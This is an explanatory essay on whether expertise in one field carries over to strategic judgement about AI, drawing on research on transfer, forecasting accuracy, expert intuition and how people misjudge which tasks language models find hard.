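# Whether competence in one field carries over to strategic judgement about AI

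## The question and the terms it needs

Strategic judgement about artificial intelligence (AI) is judgement on broad questions that cross fields: how fast the technology will advance, what will follow from it, and what to do. One such question is whether a health ministry should train fewer doctors because it expects machines to diagnose patients. Narrow competence is proven skill at a bounded kind of task, such as playing Go, writing software or running a virology laboratory. Journalists, investors and legislators often ask people with narrow competence for strategic judgement. The question is how much weight that competence should add to their answers.

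Governments have faced this question in practice. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of catastrophic risk from AI, and its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent AI researcher who left Google that month. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of long-range technological prediction, policy leaders have often deferred to an "AI expert community" of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers, although AI experts disagree deeply. Officials who defer to a divided group still have to choose whom to believe, and it helps them to know what each person is good at and whether that skill bears on the question.

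Specialists do not always draw this line sharply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online posting of an older survey, reports how respondents rated their own expertise on a scale from 0 to 9. They averaged 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the survey's questions about the future, which is a small gap for such different subjects. Self-ratings cannot show whether that confidence was misplaced. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives slightly more direct evidence. It found that 63% of respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources), and 58% did not know "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check). Its author concludes that expertise in building AI does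 not necessarily translate into expertise in AI safety. However, not knowing a term is weak evidence of poor judgement, and the participants who worried most knew slightly less about machine learning and engineering.

### Three questions about AI

People often ask an expert what an AI system can do now, when it will do more, and what that means for work, security or policy, as if these three questions were one.

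A system's capability is what it can do now under stated conditions, such as translating a two-page contract without error when the user supplies a glossary. Much of the current debate is about language models like those behind ChatGPT. These are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that answer questions and carry out tasks in words or code. Testers often measure them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with known answers. Narrow competence is useful in this testing because somebody has to know what a correct answer looks like.

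Predicting when a system will do more means forecasting the abilities of a future system that nobody can yet examine. The timing depends on computing power, money and research ideas, and skill at the task itself gives little information about any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, treats the timing as an open question. Progress could slow down or level off before 2030, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the review. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities, according to a passage quoted by Computer Weekly.

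Impact is the effect a system has once people use it. A model could pass every medical examination and still change nothing in hospitals if no insurer would cover its mistakes. The same passage describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". Researchers can narrow the gap with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance so that differences in results can be attributed to the condition. For example, a coin toss might decide which of 200 students may use a language model for an exercise. The difference between the two groups' marks then estimates the uplift, the improvement that access causes. Such a trial still covers only one exercise and one kind of student. Policymakers also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench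 measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Suppose a newspaper interviews a legal translator with twenty years' experience. If she has tried a recent system, she can say with authority whether a machine has translated a clause correctly. The newspaper then asks her when machines will manage the hardest contracts. She knows what makes those contracts hard for people, but software may not find the same things hard, and she probably knows nothing of the developers' plans. To predict what will happen to translators' wages, she needs to know about prices, legal liability and what clients will accept. She has learned some of this from her own clients, but not how a whole market behaves. The newspaper may print all three answers in the same article under the same job title.

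### Skill, evidence and transfer

She risks what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes trespassers as people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Its best-known example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found no benefit. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates makes a similar complaint about craftsmen who, because they are good at their craft, think they are also wise about the most important things.

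Ballantyne usefully describes experts in a field as people who have both enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Expertise is relative to a time, so an expert can fall out of date. Many questions are what he calls hybridized, meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology and climatology, among other fields. The questions of when AI will advance and what it will do to society are surely hybridized too. Ballantyne argues that experts who recognise that a question is hybridized, and that they command only one of the fields, have reason to be less confident.

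The usual defence is that skill learned on one task carries over to another, which psychologists call transfer. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) distinguishes near transfer, to a highly similar task, from far transfer, such as from school subjects to settings outside school. A driver who switches from a car to a van relies on near transfer, while a chess master who takes over a company's strategy relies on far transfer. "Far" is a loose term, though. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine dimensions along which the old and new situations can differ, and argues that it is misguided to give a single figure for the size of far transfer. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer for over a century, and the results bear on how often the defence holds. But as Ballantyne points out, the defence is incomplete even when it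 holds, because a person whose skills transfer perfectly may still lack the other field's evidence.

He thinks experts can honestly either learn the other field or keep confident answers for the narrower questions that their own field can settle. Experts can also speak conditionally. The translator could say that if machines stop making a certain type of error, her firm will need fewer checkers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are somewhat more lenient. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that outsiders also need a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. That requirement seems right for AI, where hardly anyone has all the relevant expertise themselves. A good outside judge may therefore be someone who has consulted well, which a list of credentials will not show.

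### Scoring a forecast

Deciding whether someone judged well requires a way to score their judgements, and verbal forecasts are hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasters rarely state their confidence in numbers and instead use words such as "possibly" or "likely". If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

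Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions, the event happens on about eighty of them. The Brier score measures error on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. Take a forecast of 80%:

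- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Brier (1950) added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his original scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

Brier worried that weather forecasters would announce probabilities they didn't believe in order to improve their scores. His rule, under which lower scores are better, removes that incentive. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the event and does not depend on *q*. The second penalizes the difference between *q* and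 *p*, and is zero only when the two are equal. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can expect a score of 0.16 by announcing 80%, 0.20 by announcing 100%, and 0.25 by announcing 50%.

Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts in a period when it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better, whereas a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The second forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Muehlhauser warns that people who forecast sport or weather, where data are plentiful, may score better than equally skilled people who forecast rare disasters.

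A single forecast provides very little evidence about calibration. Suppose two people both assign 80% to each of their predictions, but one is calibrated and the other is right only half the time. One success is 1.6 times as likely from the calibrated person (0.8 against 0.5), and even that person will fail one time in five. Twenty independent forecasts provide much more evidence, because the calibrated person should have about sixteen successes and the other about ten. The calibrated person would have ten or fewer only about three times in a thousand.

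Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They base this on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. NYU Stern's summary of the work explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, which occasionally come true.

Long records are therefore valuable, and superforecasters have them. A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. One might be a retired civil servant who has beaten most rivals on hundreds of questions, such as whether a certain president will still be in office in June. But most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting study, looked only one to six months ahead, and Muehlhauser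 thinks we can learn little from them about forecasting ten years out. So forecasting skill may itself be narrow, and whether it extends to AI needs to be tested.

### Reading a case, and the trouble with famous ones

To check someone's judgement about AI, we need to know five things: who made it, what they were competent at, which question they answered, what evidence they had, and how far off they were. Leaving one out can change the verdict. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told his fellow physicist Leo Szilard that a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and about four years later he was overseeing the first one. He was a leading nuclear physicist, and the question lay inside his field. But it concerned what was possible in future, and much of the evidence that would settle it did not yet exist. When pressed, he explained that by "remote" he meant ten percent. That forecast has a bad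 Brier score, 0.81, but events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a ten percent chance still happen one time in ten.

The post *Failures in technology forecasting?* uses this detail to argue against Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk who had both cited Fermi's remark as an expert failure. Commenters objected that calling a ten percent chance "remote" misleads listeners about as badly as a wrong forecast would. They have a point, which is a reason to record the words an expert used in public alongside any number given later.

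The evidence for other famous mistaken predictions is even weaker. Wilbur Wright's prediction in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years is known only from his own recollection in a speech seven years later. Lists of bad predictions often include the remark that there is a world market for about five computers, which the IEEE Computer Society calls "probably apocryphal". Freakonomics traces it to a stockholders' meeting in 1953, at which Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM said that the company had expected five orders for one model of machine and received eighteen. Pogue, a technology columnist, found no evidence that Bill Gates said 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody.

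Even if all of these stories were accurate, they would be a biased sample. People remember and repeat them because the predictions were wrong, and nobody compiles a list of eminent scientists who cautiously said something sensible. *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that someone looking for four striking failures would find them almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. The stories show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but they give almost no evidence of how often this happens.

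A better method is to fix the list of predictions before looking at the results. Richard Albright did this when he assessed all 100 technology predictions in *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and a co-author. Open Philanthropy judged his assessment reasonable enough not to need repeating. Surveying a whole group in advance is better still, because cautious and dull people then answer along with bold ones. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts expected volunteered statements about AI to give earlier dates than surveys do, by less than a decade. It put the effect of optimists choosing to enter the field at about two decades. Both figures are guesses, and surveying AI researchers corrects only for the first effect, because everyone surveyed chose to work on AI.

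Comparing groups also requires sorting people into them correctly, which a much-cited study of AI forecasts failed to do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. They agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), 54% of predictions put AI 10 to 25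 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He called the data "incredibly sparse", and the difference from laypeople does not show that the specialists are right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding as part of its case that AI forecasters have an underwhelming record.

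## What research outside AI says about expertise and wider judgement

Since 1901, psychologists have tested claims that mastering one demanding subject improves judgement in others, and most of the results are discouraging. Nineteenth-century schoolmasters often made such a claim for Latin, which they said trained the mind for everything else. If they were right, a brilliant engineer's views on AI policy would deserve extra weight simply because of that mastery of engineering.

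### Skills stay close to their material

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*, tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others that seem almost the same. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they had improved greatly. They then estimated the areas of other shapes, and the improvement carried over only in part. For all but one person, the improvement was smaller on unfamiliar shapes than on shapes like those they had practised with.

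A person's accuracy could differ sharply between areas of nearly the same size, as if each size required a separate skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on areas of 41 and 3.1 on areas of 42, and Thorndike and Woodworth could rule out chance as the explanation for such jumps in four of six sets of results. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were tested on marking words before and after the training. Across the experiments, improvement in one task rarely produced equal improvement in another, however similar the two looked.

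They concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. The one exception in the rectangle experiment fits this idea. That person had noticed that they tended to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, and the correction also worked on triangles. Improved skill at judging by eye mostly did not carry over. The experiments used few people and very simple tasks, so they could not show how far a complex professional skill would carry over.

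Later psychologists studied chess because it is a complex skill that they could measure, using ratings based on players' results. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. He evidently did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, not because he had a better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that masters know between 50,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

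Textbooks still repeat the 1973 finding that strong chess players remember random positions no better than weak players do, although Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the study, later helped to correct it. The experiment had only one player at each level, so it could easily miss a small difference. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually do remember random positions slightly better, though their advantage is much smaller than with real positions. A random board will sometimes contain a familiar pattern by accident. The main point still holds, because the advantage depends on how much the new material resembles what the player already knows.

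Strong chess players are better at some parts of the game than others. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009) studied strong players who specialised in different openings. On positions from their own opening, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. Some of the skill behind an expert's reputation in chess therefore applies only to the part of the game that he or she plays most.

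### The size of far transfer

The Latin teachers could reply that hard mental work may strengthen general abilities such as reasoning, which only a test of reasoning would show. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this possibility. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results in a second-order meta-analysis, which pools existing meta-analyses instead of single experiments. It covered 21,968 participants in programmes that trained working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly) or taught music, chess or video games, including some that involve physical exercise.

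The effect sizes compare the trained group's improvement with the control group's, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.30 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

| Effect of training | All studies, uncorrected | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Near transfer: working-memory training to other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer: all programmes | 0.12 | 0.00 |
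| Far transfer: chess alone | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column is more informative. Members of an active control group do something else that is mentally demanding, so the expectation of improving cannot by itself explain the difference. The correction for publication bias accounts for journals' preference for positive results. The correction matters in this field because the typical study had about 20 people in each group, and it takes about 175 to reliably detect an effect of 0.30.

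Barnett and Ceci had argued that giving a single figure for far transfer was misguided, but Sala and colleagues estimated the overall effect at zero. They admit that choosing among methods of correction involves some arbitrary judgement, and the chess figure with active controls rests on only three studies. *Cognitive Training*, a later review that Gobet also helped to write, again puts the overall effect at zero and describes the field as still unrealistically optimistic. The effect of musical training is still disputed. *Near and far transfer* reanalyses the data from another meta-analysis, published by Sala and Gobet in 2020. It argues that they excluded near-transfer results for some groups but not others, and finds a significant effect of musical training.

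Most of this training lasted weeks or months, and nobody asked the trainees to judge a national policy. The zero result therefore does not rule out that thirty years in a profession improve judgement elsewhere. But it greatly weakens the argument that we should defer to distinguished outsiders because their discipline has sharpened their minds in general.

Some people do excel in several fields. Sala and colleagues explain this by saying that people with high cognitive ability learn faster in whatever they take up. On that view, a physicist's success gives some reason to credit her judgement on economics, because she is probably clever. But an equally clever historian would deserve the same credit, since it is for general ability rather than for expertise in physics or history.

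### When to trust an expert's intuition

Many professionals nevertheless make remarkable judgements within their own work. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often sensed that a building was about to collapse and usually needed to consider only one plan. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each of them, although the training school's statistics showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they reached a common position in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

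They treat skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work reliably only under two conditions:

- the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, even if the expert cannot say what they are;
- the expert has had enough practice to learn those cues, which requires good feedback about which judgements were right.

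An environment can be regular and still involve chance. In poker, for example, good players can learn which bets are favourable even though they lose many of them. Nursing in newborn intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, and researchers who questioned them closely found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock picking fails the first condition, because any publicly known cue to a share's future would already have changed its price.

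Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, and each success must have strengthened his confidence.

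They also describe a 1992 review in which James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience produced real expertise. Chess masters, astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. The legal translator in the previous section is another example. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but arises only under conditions that researchers can specify.

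Strategic questions meet these conditions poorly. Suppose someone makes one ten-year forecast every year from the age of thirty. She sees her first result at forty, and by sixty-five she has seen twenty-six, fewer than a weather forecaster may see in a month. Her ten-year periods also overlap, so one financial crisis can spoil several forecasts while she learns only one lesson. By the time she learns it, the technology or government she was judging may no longer exist. If the question is about policy, her feedback is also incomplete, because she never sees what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.

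The two conditions apply to intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without effort. Someone who works slowly through historical frequencies and written arguments may do better than the conditions suggest. However, a famous scientist whom a journalist phones for a comment will probably answer from intuition.

### Political experts over the long run

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of experts on strategic questions. Beginning in the 1980s, he collected more than 82,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. For a typical question, the experts gave a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, they did about as well as random guessing. Simple statistical models beat even the best of them.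 Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything through one big theory.

Specialists forecasting on their own subject did no better than the people Tetlock called "dilettantes". In the discussion of their review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) point out that the dilettantes were other experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their precise area. Both groups did far better than undergraduates, so some knowledge of politics helped a great deal, while a specialist's further knowledge of one region added almost nothing. Readers often mistake the result for evidence that experts are no better than the public, and Kahneman and Klein themselves write that Tetlock's experts did not outperform untrained newspaper readers.

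The experts forecast as well on a neighbouring subject as on their own, but they were barely better than guessing on either, so there was little forecasting skill to carry over.

 

Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast years ahead. They may be right, but their reasoning is partly circular. They infer that these developments are unpredictable because experts failed to predict them, so they cannot then use that unpredictability as independent evidence for why the experts failed. Testing their explanation would require experts who forecast similar events under different conditions.

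### Intelligence analysts do better

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied fifteen analysts who worked on the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in their internal reports. One forecast, for example, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two subject experts from outside the analysts' division then checked what had happened.

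Of the analysts' 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Experience also helped. Given one event that happened and one that did not, senior analysts' forecasts gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts' forecasts did so about 91% of the time. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast.

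Roughly a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to judge clearly, so Mandel and Barnes left them out of the main analysis. Excluding them could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, but when Mandel and Barnes added the vague forecasts back with middling scores, the average score rose only to 0.090.

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) replied that the Canadian analysts and Tetlock's experts were not comparable. Tetlock's experts had done worst when they held strong theories, did not feel accountable for being wrong, and made long-range forecasts, often for five or more years ahead. The Canadian analysts looked less than a year ahead in 96% of cases and had to defend their forecasts to managers. Many of their questions may also have been easy. Over half of their forecasts earned a nearly perfect score, and good scores are easier to get when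 outcomes vary little, as with the weather in Phoenix compared with St. Louis. Experts did rate the questions for difficulty, but only afterwards, when hindsight can make outcomes look obvious.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined another 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into numbers. These were also accurate and underconfident. The study found no evidence that easy topics explained the results, partly because forecasts presented in the reports as key judgements were as good as the rest. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a key judgement can still be easy.

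The analysts' success fits poorly with Shanteau's list, which placed their profession among those where experience does not help. It fits better with the two conditions for skilled intuition, because events a few months away are more regular than events a decade away. Feedback is a less convincing explanation. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom track the accuracy of their forecasts, so the analysts may have learned from managers' criticism and from watching events, without seeing how accurate they had been. Their forecasts also relied on consultation, so their accuracy depended partly on the organisation, and an analyst who gives interviews after retiring no longer has that support.

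### Did superforecasters beat analysts by 30%?

Admirers of generalists often cite a November 2013 *Washington Post* column in which David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. If true, this would suggest that general forecasting skill is worth more than both specialised knowledge and classified information.

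The published evidence does not show that the project's forecasters were more accurate than the analysts. According to technicalities and colleagues, people usually justify the claim with an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and others, which scored the project at 0.15 and the analysts at 0.23 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better. The gap is 34.7%, but the two groups combined their forecasts in different ways. The analysts used a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is read as its probability. The project's best method surveyed forecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and pushed the combined answer towards 0 or 1. When the project's own forecasters used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

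The comparison also did not isolate superforecasters. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and a representative of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the paper had no pool of superforecasters alone. Ignatius's column also could not have relied on Goldstein's full data, which run to May 2014, months after the column appeared. One commenter, Christian Ruhl, says somebody had leaked earlier results to Ignatius.

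It isn't even clear how far the market measured specialists' knowledge, because analysts chose which questions to answer. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the rouble. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* adds that individuals who had read the reports made marginally more accurate forecasts than the market. On the direct question of whether a crowd of generalists beats a crowd of specialists, technicalities and colleagues found only one suitable study. It was also unpublished, and it gave the generalists an advantage of about 3%, much smaller than the one in the famous claim.

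There is better evidence about which individuals forecast well. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the same tournament, on 199 events over two years. Individual skill was surprisingly consistent. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, as did training in probabilistic reasoning and work in teams that discussed their reasons. Subject knowledge was thus one predictor among several, and a professional title guarantees none of the others. The participants were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about people who know nothing of politics.

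### Rank, field and the results of experiments

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested whether academics do better when the question concerns their own kind of research and an answer arrives within weeks. They paid online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and varied the incentive. For example, some workers earned more per press and others earned money for a charity. Before seeing the results, 208 academics who studied behaviour and incentives predicted how hard people would work under each of fifteen arrangements.

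DellaVigna and Pope asked academics, students and online workers to predict how much effort people would make under different incentives. Full professors were no more accurate than junior researchers, and citations, field and experience with similar experiments did not predict accuracy either. The academics as a group were more accurate than the students and online workers, but this advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope compared only how well each group ranked the incentives. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts.

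As in Tetlock's findings, some knowledge of the subject helped, but further distinction added little. These forecasters did well as a group, though, which suggests that seniority can add little even when the questions are answerable. The fields involved were closely related, mainly economics and psychology, so the study cannot show that a chemist would have done equally well.

### Why experts may not notice the limit

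Kahneman and Klein think that experts don't reliably feel less sure when they leave familiar ground, which would make these limits more harmful. In their view, an intuition based on long practice feels the same as one based on a superficial resemblance, and confidence depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. This would help explain how people can unintentionally commit what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing.

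Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) showed that feeling knowledgeable can lead people to claim knowledge they cannot have. They asked people how familiar they were with a list of financial terms that included invented ones, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance claimed more familiarity with the invented terms. In another experiment, warning participants that some terms were fake did not remove the effect. The researchers also made some participants feel more expert by giving them an easy geography quiz, and these participants then claimed to know more nonexistent places than other participants did.

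This evidence concerns people who *think* they are experts. In 2024 the same three researchers reported that real knowledge of a subject gives modest protection against overclaiming, since people who knew more claimed less familiarity with invented terms. The danger is therefore greatest where confidence exceeds knowledge, as it may when someone with a deserved reputation in one field answers questions about another.

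People can also overestimate how well they understand the way things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked, participants rated their original understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts and procedures, where people can more easily check whether they know the answer. Other researchers have found the same drop in ratings when people try to explain public policies. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) tried three times to replicate a further finding, that trying to explain a policy also makes people's political views more moderate, and failed each time.

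Education does not reliably stop people from overestimating their own understanding. Matthew Fisher and Keil (2016) found that better-educated people judged their understanding of generally familiar topics fairly accurately, but overrated their ability to explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. They had forgotten much of the detail without noticing. The participants were graduates, and practising specialists who use the detail every week may forget less of it. But the finding fits the many experts who now manage, advise on or give interviews about work they last did years ago.

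### What to expect when experts judge something new

By default, then, we should expect an expert who takes up a strategic question to do about as well as an equally able and well-informed person from another field. We should expect more from the expert the more the new question has in common with their old work. If the legal translator moves from contracts to patents, she can still recognise a mistranslated condition, so she should judge machine translations of patents nearly as well as those of contracts. She might also be able to predict whether next year's system will pass her firm's own test, if she has watched several earlier systems take it and compared her guesses with the results.

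Her experience should help her much less to predict how many translators Europe will employ in fifteen years. She has learned to read cues in texts, but this question is about markets and law, and nobody will be able to correct her until then. She could usefully bring from her own work the habit of adjusting for the direction in which errors usually go, as the person in the rectangle experiment did.

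## How people guess which tasks a language model can do

Most people who judge a language model don't know how its developers built it, but they know a lot about other people, so they judge it roughly as they would a new colleague. They consider how hard tasks would be for a person, watch the model attempt a few, and form a view of its ability, which they use to predict how it will do on everything else. Similarly, a manager who sees a new employee calm a furious client will reasonably assume that she can also answer routine letters.

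Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) formalise this habit in *Human Learning about AI*. In their model, the chance of success rises with ability and falls with task difficulty. The model also treats success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability. Examiners use similar models to analyse standardised tests. These models suit people quite well, because someone who can solve the hard questions in a subject can usually solve the easy ones too. This reasoning causes problems when people apply it to a machine and still measure difficulty by what is hard for humans.

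### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had about a billion years to improve animals' senses and movement, so people use them without effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. If he was right, how hard a task feels to a person depends on how human brains evolved, and different tasks may be hard for a machine.

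Part of the paradox is out of date, because language models can now keep up a conversation on almost any subject. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still lists socialising as hard for computers, along with grasping objects and recognising emotions. The paradox holds up better in vision. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Three ordinary people had all answered each question correctly. The researchers gave eight AI systems three attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of all the questions but only 27.5% of those that involved counting.

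These figures exaggerate how often such a system miscounts in everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed the questions that AI systems already answered reliably. They show that some tasks are easy for people and hard for the best models, but not how common such tasks are. The weakness may also be shrinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 10.7% of the same counting questions, although the comparison would be biased against it if the researchers used it to choose which questions to remove.

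Other tests had similar results. In *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), a perception test that uses visual strokes and scratching sounds, people scored about 85% on the standard style from the visual strokes alone, and leading models scored below 10%. *KidVis* (2026) reports that models do worse than people on elementary visual tasks and that making the models larger does not reliably close the gap.

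The paradox does not imply that machines are good at whatever people find hard, and machines also differ from one another. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), GPT-5-mini averaged 48% on simple visual tasks that involved counting and 61% on the others, yet scored 100% on three of the seven kinds of task that used grids. Gemma-4 did slightly better on the counting tasks than on the rest. What people and machines find hard can differ even among pictures of the same type. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) compared people's confidence with an image classifier's on ten photographs, and for two of them the people were fairly confident while the classifier was not.

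### From a hard proof to a tray of eggs

Suppose someone watches a model solve a hard mathematics problem and wonders whether it could count the eggs in a photograph. She begins by thinking it equally likely to be strong or weak. From her experience of people, she assumes that a strong candidate would solve such a problem 60% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time, and that they would count the eggs correctly 99% and 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

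After the model solves the problem, her probability that it is strong rises from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. She then estimates the probability that it will count the eggs correctly as 0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.80, which is over 97%. Her arithmetic is correct, and her conclusion would be sensible if she were judging a person. But she assumes that anything able to solve the problem must find counting easy, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the counting questions show how wrong that assumption can be.

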